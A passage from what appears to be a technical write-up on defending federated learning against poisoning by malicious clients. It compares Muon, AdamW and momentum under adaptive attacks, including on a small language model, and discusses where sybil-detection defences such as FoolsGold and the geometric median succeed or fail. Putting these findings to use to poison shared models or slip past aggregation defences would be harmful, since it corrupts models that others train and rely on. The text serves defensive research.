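The experiment used CIFAR-10 with strongly non-IID data and 25 clients, five of them malicious. The server averaged the clients' momenta in pairs and took an approximate geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the averages. With ResNet-18, Muon reached 88.0 per cent accuracy without an attack and 74.0 per cent under an adaptive attack. The next best optimiser, which used only the signs of the combined momentum, reached 41.3 per cent under the same attack. However, accuracy on Muon's weakest class fell from 72.4 to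 25.1 per cent. This matters for targeted poisoning because average accuracy can remain high even when the model does badly on one class.

More averaging over time did not always improve accuracy. The table shows Muon's accuracy under the adaptive attack for different values of $1-\beta$, the weight on the newest gradient.

| Weight on the newest gradient | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 (no momentum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
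| Accuracy (per cent) | 51.0 | 74.0 | 82.7 | 73.4 |

Malinovsky and colleagues also trained a 38-million-parameter language model on short stories, with seven honest and two malicious clients. Under one of the stronger attacks, perplexity per byte (lower is better) rose from 1.875 to 1.938 with Muon and from 2.268 to 2.358 with AdamW, a variant of Adam that the server ran after the same robust aggregation. Muon was clearly the better optimiser here, but the attack did about equal harm to both.

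Under the milder attacks, plain averaging did as well as the robust rule, the geometric median, or better. The geometric median did better under a stronger attack, in which the attackers chose the most harmful of four messages after checking each one's effect on the rule's output. Accuracy then fell from 88.7 to 10.0 per cent with plain averaging and from 88.1 to 36.5 per cent with the geometric median. The convergence guarantee requires that fewer than half of the clients be Byzantine. Even then, an error remains that grows with the differences between honest clients' data, and momentum cannot reduce it.

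Muon could make small leftovers of an attack more harmful. Suppose the combined momentum is a diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 0.1, where the 10 comes from honest clients and the 0.1 is left from a poisoned update. Under SGD, the poison moves the model a hundredth as far as the honest signal. After exact orthogonalisation, both move it equally far. Real honest gradients usually contribute something in every direction, which would dilute the poison. Still, a defence that only reduces sybils' weights may be less effective before Muon than before SGD.

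### What the server should compare

The best quantity to compare is the last one that still reflects the client's own gradients, before any step that equalises the size of the parameters or mixes in other clients' gradients.

| Optimiser | What clients send | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Any optimiser run by the server | Gradients | The gradients or their histories |
| Momentum with a shared buffer | The buffer mixed with a gradient | The gradient, after subtracting the shared part |
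| Worker momentum | The client's own buffer | The buffers or their histories |
| Adam on the clients, shared moments | Parameters and both moments | The gradient recovered from the first moment |
| Muon on the server | The client's own momentum | The momentum, before orthogonalisation |
| Muon on the clients | A model and the client's momentum | The uncorrected momentum, if the server can check it |

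There is some evidence that sybils still resemble each other when training uses momentum. Fung and colleagues used momentum of 0.9 in their VGGFace2 runs, where FoolsGold stopped nearly every attack. They did not vary the optimiser in those runs, so the results do not show whether momentum made the sybils easier or harder to detect.

The evidence for Adam and Muon comes from a different kind of defence, one that trusts clients that agree. Chen and colleagues used Krum against reversed gradients, and Malinovsky and colleagues used a geometric median against attacks on overall accuracy. Neither set of results shows whether sybils with a shared targeted goal would have more similar recovered gradients or momenta than honest clients. A direct test would repeat the one-digit and IID experiments with each optimiser and measure the similarities before and after the optimiser's rescaling step.
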